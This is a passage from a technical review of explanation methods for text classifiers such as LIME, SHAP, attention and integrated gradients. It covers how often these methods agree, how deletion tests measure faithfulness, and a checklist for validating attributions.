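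The SVM produced only labels, so the researchers gave LIME a probability of 0.999 for the predicted label and 0.001 for the other. A review just past the decision boundary therefore had the same output as one far beyond it. This probably added noise to LIME's lists for the SVM, so the reported agreement between those lists and the coefficients, and between the SVM and the other models under LIME, may be too low.

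Two models do not always select more similar words when they predict the same label than when they predict different ones. On SST, the SVM and the LSTM usually did. With LIME on Yelp, and with all three methods on fake reviews, the similarity was no higher when the labels matched, and sometimes lower. One possible reason is that the lists ignore whether a word pushes the prediction toward one label or the other. If one model labels a review positive because of "good" and another labels it negative because of "not good", "good" can be near the top of both lists.

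Longer texts had less similar lists, and the effect grew with k. Chance explains some of this, since random top-ten lists have an average similarity of 0.34 in a text with 20 distinct words and 0.06 in a text with 100. Lai and colleagues correlated length with the raw similarity, so their result doesn't show how much agreement beyond chance falls with length. Chance similarity also affects their finding that the lists were not clearly more similar for small k. On SST, similarity mostly rose with k, but the similarity of random lists also rises with k.

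They also expected texts with a more varied vocabulary to produce less similar lists and found the opposite. They measured variety as the number of distinct words divided by the number of tokens. This ratio falls as texts get longer (its correlation with length was −0.92 on Yelp), so it mostly measured length again.

The researchers then pooled the selected words from all texts and calculated the entropy of their distribution, which is high when a method selects many different words about equally often. Entropy was generally highest for the neural networks and lowest for XGBoost. When entropy is low, the same few words recur across explanations, which makes it easier to learn what the model does but doesn't show whether the words are right. The difference in entropy may explain some of the low agreement between the networks and the older models. It can't be the only cause, because the SVM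 and XGBoost did not differ consistently from each other.

As expected, adjectives were more common among the selected words for sentiment than for fake reviews. Pronouns were not always prominent for fake reviews, although earlier work had suggested that they help to detect them. The LSTM's attention strongly favored nouns. Determiners such as "the" were underrepresented everywhere. In most cases, LIME and SHAP brought the mix of word types closer to that of the texts as a whole, but a random choice of words would match the texts almost perfectly, so a closer match is not in itself a merit.

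### Attention and LIME on a recurrent network and a transformer

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested whether the low correlations Jain and Wallace found for attention were peculiar to attention. They used the same kind of bidirectional LSTM and added DistilBERT, with attention rollout in place of raw attention weights. They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal values for a text with those for a neutral input. They also included Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, two approximations of SHAP based on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively. They used 500 test texts from each of two sentiment tasks and three tasks with pairs of sentences.

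The table gives Kendall's τ. The first three rows show the lowest and highest averages for the five data sets.

| Comparison | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.04 to 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.22 to 0.81 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| Mean, attention with the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Mean, the other methods with each other | 0.43 | 0.11 |

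The last row leaves out each SHAP approximation's comparison with the method it is based on. In the remaining comparisons, the two methods put about 71% of word pairs in the same order for the LSTM and 55% for DistilBERT, where chance is 50%.

On the LSTM, attention clearly agreed least with the other methods. On DistilBERT, it agreed with them slightly better than they agreed with each other, so judging by agreement alone would favor attention. Neely and colleagues took this as a reason to stop using agreement as the standard. If faithful methods must agree, at most one of these methods could be close to the truth, and the correlations don't show which.

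The LSTM results are also weaker evidence against attention than they look. Replacing the LSTMs' attention weights with equal weights changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on every data set. This means the networks hardly needed attention by Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test, so there was little reason to expect the attention weights to identify the important words.

The low agreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP on DistilBERT is more worrying. On SST sentences, τ was 0.04 for DistilBERT, compared with 0.81 for the LSTM. Both methods are meant to approximate the same quantity, so they can't both be accurate when their rankings are unrelated, unless they treat missing words differently. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the two aren't interchangeable, which seems too mild.

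*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) expands the same researchers' 2021 argument and reports the same correlations. In one film-review sentence, nearly every method highlighted "technically", the word a reader would notice, and the heat maps looked much alike. The average τ was still only 0.01 because the methods disagreed about the other words. The paper recommends trying several methods and asking people whether the results match their intuition. This would find the most plausible explanation, but it wouldn't show which one is faithful. The 2021 paper's advice to use separate diagnostic tests was better for judging faithfulness.

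### How practitioners settle conflicts

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Most said that two explanations conflicted if their top features differed (21 people), if a feature's direction differed (19) or if the order of the features differed (18). Almost nobody compared the scores themselves, because 24 of the 25 thought that scores from different methods were not comparable.

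The researchers then applied six methods to an LSTM that sorted news items into four topics with 91% accuracy. They set k to 11, a quarter of the average text length. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1. Random rankings of 44 words would score only about 0.02 on this strict measure, so these scores are not as low as they seem. The gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top words, compared with the 25% expected by chance. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6, while those of KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works by hiding words, were about 0.2 to 0.4.

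Krishna and colleagues studied how people resolve conflicts between explanations by showing 25 industry practitioners and academics pairs of explanations for a model that predicts reoffending from seven facts about a defendant. When a pair conflicted, participants could choose either explanation or neither. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was offered and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. Their common reasons, none of which came from testing the model, were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

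Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Half relied on personal rules, such as using a favorite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no way of deciding, and only two mentioned measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

### Newer encoders and large language models

All these studies used models that are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues applied five methods to DeBERTa-v3, an improved relative of BERT with about 400 million parameters. The model sorted 5,000 medical abstracts into five categories without training on the task. It found 75% to 86% of the abstracts on cancer, heart, digestive and nervous diseases, but only 6% of those on general conditions such as fever and fatigue. The methods' top-20 lists were more similar in the four specific categories than in the general one.

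If this pattern is reliable, low agreement between methods could help flag doubtful predictions when the correct label is unknown. However, the evidence comes from comparing five categories, one of which was very unlike the others. General abstracts may also spread the evidence for their category over more words, which would lower agreement even for correct predictions.

*PLEX* (2025) uses a language-model classifier that detects emotions to compare LIME with a new method that doesn't delete words. The two methods ranked the same word first nearly 80% of the time. The overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three, then rose steadily for longer lists. This rise is weak evidence that the methods agree on the broader set of important words, because long lists from a short sentence are bound to overlap. In a ten-word sentence, any two lists of eight words share at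 least six.

*DMDIntel* compares explanations for two small open-weight language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. SHAP ranked the same two slurs highest for both models on a hateful sentence. A method based on principal components gave substantially different top words for the two models on a negative sentence. *DMDIntel* counts consistency across models as a strength of its own method. This is debatable, since two models may rely on different words, in which case a faithful method should give different lists. Each example is also a single sentence, which is too little evidence to rank the methods.

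*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) measures how stable attention rankings are across slightly different versions of one language model. Adding random noise to the model's weights produced ten versions whose rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.64. Spearman's correlation, like τ, is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The order of "not" and "bad" reversed in 40% of comparisons, and that of "extremely" and "poor" in 50%. Among 59 pairs of neighboring tokens, 88% reversed in more than 10% of comparisons. That share fell to 14.5% when the versions came from separate fine-tuning runs, which is closer to how models differ in practice. The paper calls these results preliminary.

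A more general argument in the same paper is that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two versions of a model divide the credit for "not bad" slightly differently between the two words, a faithful ranking has to change with the version, so a stable ranking must be wrong about at least one of them. Reporting the words as tied avoids this contradiction but makes the ranking incomplete.

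Raw attention still agrees poorly with other methods. Eggen and colleagues looked at a few sentences and found weak and inconsistent correlations between a transformer's attention weights and Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effect of two words. Gradients with respect to the attention weights correlated more strongly with the Shapley values.

The largest recent comparison of model families, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), mostly concerns tabular data. It used 24 data sets and kept only the cases for which four tree-based models and a logistic regression all made the same prediction. The Spearman correlation of SHAP rankings averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In 77% of all pairs, at least one of the top three features differed. This supports Lai and colleagues' finding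 that models can predict the same label while relying on different features.

The size of the gap is less certain, because Thackshanaramana used an exact version of SHAP for the trees and a sampled version for the logistic regression. One data set had 856 word features, and 1,000 samples are probably too few to score that many accurately. With LIME, which works the same way on both kinds of model, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08, although this test covered only five data sets. Lai and colleagues' results for LIME fit the same pattern.

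Thackshanaramana also reports a correlation of 1.000 between XGBoost models trained with different random seeds and concludes that training variation explains none of the gap. This conclusion is probably mistaken, because XGBoost makes no random choices with its default settings, so the models were most likely identical. The neural network results are more informative. Pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.55, barely higher than the 0.51 between a neural network and a linear or tree-based model. Retraining a neural network may therefore change an explanation almost as much as switching to another type of model.

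### Agreement on membership and agreement on order

Two methods can agree on which features matter but not on their order. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reports an example from a model that predicts loan defaults from 17 features. The top-ten lists from SHAP and LIME shared eight features, an overlap of 0.80. The rank correlation (τ) for those eight was only 0.43 and was not statistically significant. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP, and the two top-three lists shared only one feature.

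Even the agreement on which features make the list is modest. Two random lists of ten from 17 features share about six on average, and about one pair in 20 shares eight or more. With only eight features to order, a τ of 0.43 could easily be due to chance as well. The study used tabular data rather than text, but the same calculations apply to the words in a short sentence.

Pratama and Tseng's system averaged the SHAP and LIME scores before a language model turned the top factors into a written explanation. Their results made them doubt the averaging, because it gives a ranking that neither method produced. They suggest combining the two sets of top factors instead, for instance by keeping only the features on both lists and weighting them equally. In highlighted text, this would mean giving all the shared words the same shade, regardless of rank.

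Shorter texts might also reduce disagreement between methods. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, split news articles into segments, explained the summary of each segment separately and found much less disagreement. However, a segment has fewer sentences to choose from, so some of the gain in top-k overlap may be due to chance.

### Whether agreement shows quality

Jain and Wallace treated agreement with other methods as a condition for faithful attention weights. This is sensible because two methods that make independent errors will seldom pick the same wrong word. In a text with 50 distinct words, two random choices match only one time in 50. When very different methods both rank "rude" first, the classifier's output most likely depends on it. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens applied similar reasoning to spans, arguing that methods that select different words in the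 same phrase may have found the same cue.

Different methods' errors often aren't independent. LIME and KernelSHAP both feed the classifier altered sentences, so unusual predictions on those sentences can mislead both methods in the same way. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP share most of their calculations. In Kamp and colleagues' experiments on random labels, each method tended to select tokens of certain types and in certain positions. Two methods that both tend to select tokens near the start of a text will agree more often without being more faithful. Agreement between LIME and a gradient method is therefore better evidence than agreement between two gradient methods.

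Disagreement between rankings is harder to interpret. Neely and colleagues argue that several rankings can be equally faithful, because each captures a different part of the model's behavior. For example, in the earlier logistic-regression illustrations, "not" has a weight of 0.9 and occurs in 70% of training reviews, while "waiter" has a weight of 0.3 and occurs in 3%. Compared with a review that lacks the word, "not" adds 0.9 to the log-odds and "waiter" adds 0.3. Compared with the average review, which already includes some of each word's effect, "not" adds 0.9 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.27 and "waiter" adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.03) = 0.29. "Not" ranks higher in the first comparison and "waiter" in the second, yet both rankings are correct for the same model.

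Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, found the same effect in simulations with known feature effects. They trained a network on data in which one feature had an average value of 2 and added 1 to the outcome per unit. The plain gradient gave this feature a score of about 1 in every case, since it measures sensitivity to small changes. Gradient × input gave it about 2 on average. Integrated gradients also averaged about 2 with a baseline of zero, but about 0 with the feature's mean as the baseline. They argue that most disagreement between methods comes from such differences in what the methods measure, not from their quality.

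*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes from this that disagreement between two methods is informative only if they explain the same output, compare it with the same baseline and alter the text in the same way. The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same number, such as the probability or the log-odds, and score the same units of text, then comparing how they treat missing words.

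These checks are worth doing, but the conclusion goes slightly too far. Anyone who must show a crisis responder a single list needs to know that a seemingly minor setting decides whether "not" is on it, even if both versions of the list are correct. Disagreement can also reveal errors when two procedures are supposed to estimate the same quantity, such as two runs of LIME with the same settings.

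## Testing whether the selected words change the prediction

To test the selected words, researchers remove them from the text, run the classifier again and measure how far the label's probability falls. This is more direct than comparing the methods' rankings, which can't show which list describes the classifier because two methods can agree on the wrong words. Deletion tests are the most common measure of faithfulness, although a text with words missing may be unlike anything the classifier saw in training.

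### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures that many later studies have adopted. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted label's probability after removing the selected words. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(the words alone)

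Suppose a neural classifier gives the invented review "the food was not good and the waiter was rude" a probability of 0.90 for "negative". Without "not", "good" and "rude", the probability is 0.35. With those three words alone, it is 0.80. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the words are removed, 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A good list of words has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, which is easy to get wrong because the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better.

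A list can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the earlier case where "rude" and "awful" are each enough for a negative label, "rude" alone has a sufficiency near 0, which is good, and a comprehensiveness near 0, which is bad. Comprehensiveness is low because "awful" keeps the label negative when "rude" is removed, even though "rude" was a correct choice.

The logistic regression from the earlier example, which gives the review a probability of 0.80, shows a less obvious bias.

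| List | p without the words | p of the words alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: rude, not, waiter | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.67 | −0.14 |
| Absolute: rude, good, not | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Both lists report the coefficients correctly, but the signed list scores better on both measures. "Good" is evidence against the label, so removing it raises the label's probability. Deletion tests therefore give better scores to lists that contain only supporting words, which puts attention at a disadvantage because its weights have no sign. The negative sufficiency means the classifier gives the label a higher probability from the three words alone than from the whole review.

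### Several list lengths, label flips and random words

A score for a single k may depend heavily on the k chosen, so DeYoung and colleagues also remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the drops, a measure called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Their formula includes the case where no tokens are removed, which always gives a drop of zero, so it divides by six and comprehensiveness can't exceed 5/6, or 0.83. Eggen and colleagues use 0%, 10%, 20% and 50% and divide by five, which limits comprehensiveness to 0.60. Miok and colleagues use a measure on which lower scores are better. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable.

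Another measure, which Serrano and Smith used for attention, is the share of words that must be deleted, in ranked order, before the label changes. In the logistic-regression example, deleting "rude" is enough, so the share is one token in ten for a ranking that starts with "rude" and two in ten for one that starts with "waiter" and then "rude". This measure works even if the classifier returns only labels. But if a classifier labels an empty text negative, some negative reviews will keep that label no matter how many words are deleted.

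Each of these measures needs a baseline of randomly chosen words, because deleting almost any word changes the prediction somewhat. In the logistic-regression example, deleting one of the eight distinct words at random lowers the probability by 0.07 on average, while deleting "rude" lowers it by 0.47.

### Attention, gradients and LIME on seven data sets

DeYoung and colleagues applied attention, gradients and LIME to the same classifier for each data set, so only the method varied. Five of the classifiers combined BERT with a recurrent network and an attention layer. For two data sets with texts of several thousand tokens, the classifiers used older word vectors instead of BERT. The table gives comprehensiveness, averaged over the list lengths.

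| Data set | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.058 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 |
| Fact checking | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 |
| e-SNLI sentence pairs | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 |
| Yes/no questions (long texts) | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
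| Medical trials (long texts) | −0.001 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 |

LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven data sets and the best sufficiency on six. Attention beat random words clearly on film reviews but only barely on fact checking. On e-SNLI, its sufficiency (0.583) was worse than that of random words (0.487). The last two rows are weak evidence about the methods because those classifiers had F1 scores below 0.5.

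Attention matched human rationales best on five of the seven data sets. On film reviews, it scored 0.417 on a measure of how highly a ranking places the words that people marked, compared with 0.280 for LIME. However, LIME did better on the deletion test for film reviews, and on e-SNLI it did better on both tests.

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) compared groups of methods on a list of diagnostic properties, using three tasks with human annotations and three model architectures, according to the thesis *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022). A method may look best on one property but not on another, as happened with attention and LIME on film reviews.

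### Texts unlike the training data

Removing words can leave fragments such as "food was and the waiter was", which the classifier has probably never seen. The usual objection is that nobody can tell whether the prediction changed because information was missing or because the text was strange. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) don't find this objection convincing for a single trained model, since removing the words certainly caused the change.

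Their own objection is that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's response to inputs that were not in that data depends partly on chance factors, such as its random starting weights.

They imagine a BERT classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with BERT's mask token, which never occurred in the classifier's training data. Suppose the classifier gives "awful" a 0.98 probability of being negative. If it happens to give the mask token 0.70, the importance of "awful" is the difference, 0.28. If a different training run gives the mask token 0.20, the importance is 0.78, although both runs learned the same thing about "awful".

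Some ways of removing a token cause more trouble than others. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on film-review sentences and on sentence pairs. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random in five ways:

- deleting the tokens and closing the gap
- replacing them with the mask token
- blocking the model's attention to them
- setting their embeddings to zero
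- averaging the predictions over likely replacement words from a language model.

The same tokens were missing each time, so lower accuracy suggested that the classifier handled that kind of removal less well. Blocking attention and using the mask token worked best. Plain deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa on film reviews, and zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT. Averaging over replacement words produces the most natural sentences, but it was often more than ten points worse than the best option, possibly because the replacements add evidence of their own, as "great" would in "the waiter was great".

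As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on incomplete texts. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six data sets, but it raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing tokens.

That adds little extra work for anyone still building a classifier. It is less useful for a classifier already in use, because retraining produces a different model, and explanations of the new model may not describe the original.

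Another retraining test removes the top-ranked words from all the training texts, trains a new model and measures how much worse it performs. This avoids giving the model unfamiliar inputs, but it evaluates a whole set of explanations at once. It also can't distinguish words the original model didn't rely on from words it did rely on but that other words can replace, as Verma's experiment with the fake-news vocabulary showed.

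### Why deletion tests may favor LIME

LIME scores words by deleting some of them and measuring how the prediction changes, which is almost a deletion test. If a classifier's predictions change in odd ways when sentences are broken, LIME's scores will include those changes, and LIME will do better on the test for having predicted them.

Hase and colleagues' results give some idea of how large this advantage is. They compared LIME with integrated gradients, which doesn't delete words, on ordinary BERT classifiers and on ones trained with incomplete texts. The table shows LIME's lead in hundredths of a probability, calculated from their scores.

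| Data set | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, retrained | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 48 | 32 | 24 | 6 |
| Yes/no questions | 35 | 24 | 19 | 11 |
| Medical trials | 21 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| Fact checking | 16 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Reading comprehension | 24 | 17 | 18 | 11 |

LIME's lead shrank on every data set and both measures after the classifiers were retrained to handle missing words, but it never disappeared. Part of LIME's success on ordinary classifiers therefore probably comes from the unfamiliarity of texts with missing words, and part of it seems real. The table can't show exactly how large each part is, because the retrained classifiers may also differ in other ways.

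Hase and colleagues also tried random search, which relies on no theory of importance. It draws many random sets of words, scores each with the deletion test and keeps the best, whereas a random baseline does not use the scores. With about 1,000 runs of the model per text, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A more efficient search, which improves a set by small changes, did best.

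They recommend this more efficient search for classifiers trained on incomplete texts. It's a reasonable choice if the user's goal is an explanation with a high score. However, if a method uses the test to choose its words, a good result on the same test isn't independent evidence of faithfulness.

### Planted cues

A test with a known answer avoids much of this problem. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposes a protocol for checking whether importance scores reveal shortcuts that a classifier has learned. LIME revealed one such shortcut, the word "Posting" in newsgroup headers, but researchers usually don't know in advance which shortcuts a classifier uses unless they plant one in the training data.

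A developer could add the made-up word "zelph" to a fifth of the negative training reviews and to none of the positive ones. After training, the developer adds "zelph" to some positive test reviews. If the predictions for most of them change to negative, the classifier has learned to use the word, and a faithful method should rank "zelph" at or near the top for those reviews. Two simple scores for the method are the word's average rank and the share of reviews in which it is among the top k words.

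LIME has no built-in advantage in this test, because the test doesn't score a method by deleting the words it selected. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* found that settings earlier work had dismissed as inferior sometimes detected shortcuts better than the recommended settings. A good result for "gradients" or "LIME" in general therefore doesn't replace testing the specific settings in use.

A single unusual word is easy to find, so a method that identifies "zelph" may still mishandle "not good". A harder test would use two made-up words that determine the label only when they occur together. Planting made-up words also requires training a new classifier, so the result applies to the original only if the two classifiers behave alike in other respects.

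### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Eggen and colleagues tested BERT classifiers on three data sets. They ranked words by the absolute size of their scores and replaced them with the mask token. The table gives comprehensiveness, for which their maximum is 0.60.

| Method | Film-review sentences | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Raw attention from CLS | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
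| Attention from CLS × gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Raw attention beat random words in every case, but gradient-weighted attention beat raw attention by a wide margin. SHAP hides words much as LIME does, so its resemblance to the test might have given it an advantage too. But gradient-weighted attention had better comprehensiveness than SHAP on full film reviews, so this resemblance doesn't guarantee a better score. SHAP had better sufficiency on those reviews (0.179 against 0.208; lower is better).

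*Contrast-CAT* introduces a method that compares a text's internal activations with those of texts for which the classifier gives the label a very low probability. The evaluation used BERT and up to 2,000 texts from each of four sentiment data sets, and removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. A good ranking should produce a large drop in the first case and a small one in the second, while a random ranking should produce about the same drop in both. The results are averaged over the four data sets.

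| Method | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.389 | 0.158 |
| Attention rollout | 0.319 | 0.199 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.071 | 0.689 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.696 | 0.075 |

Raw attention again contains information about importance. For attention × gradient, however, removing the words it ranked least important did nearly ten times as much damage as removing those it ranked most important. The method seems to have ranked the words in reverse. Reversing the ranking would give scores of 0.689 and 0.071, almost identical to Contrast-CAT's. The most likely cause is a reversed sign, which could happen if the program used the gradient of the training loss, since the loss falls as the label's probability rises.

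If so, the reported improvement of 1.30 times over the best competitor would mostly disappear. Contrast-CAT also uses a deletion test to discard its weaker candidate explanations, so its advantage is at least as large as LIME's.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares importance scores with the effects of masking one token at a time in BERT. The correlation for attention rollout was only 0.08 on film-review sentences and 0.04 on full reviews. The correlations for integrated gradients were −0.05 and 0.00, respectively.

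The best method in the comparison was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network to divide the output score among the words. This version treats the attention weights as constants and propagates relevance only through the value vectors, which resembles the earlier correction of multiplying attention by w · vₜ. It reached 0.52 on sentences, compared with 0.22 for a version that also propagates relevance through the attention weights.

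Single deletions are an imperfect standard too. You et al. also removed tokens cumulatively and measured how much more damage came from removing the most important tokens first. On full reviews, the difference was 3.14 when tokens were ranked by their single-deletion effects and 6.75 with the best propagation method, possibly because single deletions can miss the influence of redundant words. Integrated gradients scored −0.72, worse than a random order would on average.

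In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about integrated gradients from You and colleagues. Testing DistilBERT on film-review sentences, Kancharla judged integrated gradients more faithful and stable than SHAP or attention rollout. Rollout often highlighted punctuation, stop words and the CLS token. However, Kancharla ran no deletion test and judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words could plausibly have influenced the prediction, so highlights on "wonderful" and "engaging" are evidence of plausibility. The two studies also used different models, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the scores of You and colleagues are better evidence about faithfulness.

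Mihaila rejects deletion tests altogether because the resulting texts are unnatural, networks can compensate for missing words, and there is no known right answer to check against. For high-stakes uses, Mihaila prefers to measure agreement with human rationales. On that measure, LIME and raw attention were too close to separate on sentiment, given margins of error of about 0.03, but attention scored clearly higher on hate speech. The objections to deletion tests are sound, but using human rationales doesn't resolve them, because agreement with annotators is evidence only that an explanation is plausible.

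These deletion tests from 2025 and 2026 confirm that raw attention is better than chance and worse than several alternatives, but none of them includes LIME. The evidence comparing attention directly with LIME therefore still comes mostly from DeYoung and colleagues' older classifiers.

### Clinical notes, from logistic regression to a transformer

*Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (Naylor, French and colleagues, 2021) used two measures that don't involve deleting words. Its models predicted whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using simulated admission notes. The simplest was logistic regression and the most complex was BigBird, a BERT-like model for long texts. BigBird ranked patients slightly better, with an area under the ROC curve of 83.6 against 81.1 for logistic regression (100 is perfect and 50 is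 chance).

The first measure, infidelity, adds random noise to the numbers that represent a text, then compares the change in output that the explanation implies with the actual change. The second, the local Lipschitz value, measures how unstable the importance scores are. Naylor and colleagues replaced about one word in ten with a similar word, divided the change in the importance scores by the change in the input, and kept the largest result for each note. Lower values are better on both measures.

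| Model and explanation | Infidelity | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, true contributions | 0.00192 | 1.84 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 0.00184 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 0.00195 | 1.08 |
| BigBird, integrated gradients | 0.0344 | 21.5 |
| BigBird, plain gradient | 0.0643 | 32.8 |

SHAP scored better than the true contributions on both infidelity and stability, even though the true contributions are the correct explanation of the logistic regression. Naylor and colleagues call the infidelity result counterintuitive. It may come from a mismatch of scale, because the true contributions add up to log-odds while the infidelity measure may track probabilities. High stability doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because one that gave the same scores for every text would be perfectly stable but useless.

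LIME's infidelity score was also close to that of the true explanation, although their word lists could differ greatly. For one patient, SHAP's list matched the true list except for a single word, while LIME's shared only "intubated" and the word stem "unrespons" with the true list. Lopardo and Garreau found much higher overlaps on reviews, but reviews are far shorter than admission notes.

The gap between BigBird and logistic regression is hard to interpret. BigBird receives embeddings and logistic regression receives TF-IDF values, so the same amount of noise or change in the input isn't equivalent for the two models.

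*Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) tests LIME on a classifier that predicts length of stay from hospital discharge summaries, some over a thousand tokens long. It compares LIME's deletion curves with curves for random tokens and examines LIME's highest-scoring tokens in 20 summaries. Uninformative tokens were a recurring problem. Although LIME easily beats random words on shorter texts, whether it does so on long documents therefore needs to be checked for each classifier.

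### Checking one's own seeds

No single measure is safe, but a few cheap checks together can locate most faults.

1. **Fix the settings.** Choose the model, the method, several values of k (such as 1, 3, 5 and 10) and about 200 texts before looking at any results. Always score the label that the model predicted.
2. **Try the test on a logistic regression.** With word-presence features, no other list can beat the k largest positive weights on log-odds, so any other result means an error in the test program.
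3. **Compare with random words.** Measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the selected words and for 20 random lists with the same number of tokens. Remove the lowest-ranked words as well. Do all this once by deletion and once with a mask token, if the model has one.
4. **Turn the content-word filter on and off.** For filtered lists, draw the random words from content words only, since removing these usually matters more than removing "the".
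5. **Repeat the runs.** Run LIME with ten random seeds and, if possible, retrain the classifier a few times.
6. **Plant a cue.** Train a copy of the classifier with a made-up word and check where the method ranks it.

With 200 texts, four values of k, two measures and 21 lists, step 3 takes 33,600 predictions for each kind of removal. A small classifier can handle this easily. For a large language model, using only two values of k and five random lists reduces the total to 4,800. If the difference between two methods varies across texts with a standard deviation of 0.20, the average over 200 texts has a standard error of 0.014, so a gap below about 0.03 could be due to chance.

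| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The selected words do no better than random ones, and the method misses the planted cue | The method doesn't find what this kind of model relies on |
| The selected words do no better than random ones, but the method finds the planted cue | The evidence is redundant or spread over many words, so a short list can't explain the prediction |
| Removing the lowest-ranked words does more damage than removing the highest | The signs are reversed, or the scores explain the wrong label |
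| The first word does well, but the next few do no better than random ones | The lower ranks are noise, as with very peaked attention |
| Comprehensiveness is high, but the words alone don't restore the prediction | The list lacks context, such as the "not" before "good" |
| The words matter under deletion but not under masking, or the reverse | The classifier is reacting to damaged text |
| The filtered list has a much smaller effect | The filter removed a function word that the classifier used |
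| The list changes between LIME runs | LIME has too few samples, or the words are nearly tied |
| The list is stable between LIME runs but changes after retraining | Different versions of the model rely on different words, often because the words are correlated |

If several of these results occur together, the planted cue is the best one to investigate first, because a method that misses a word known to have changed the label needs fixing before its other results are worth interpreting.
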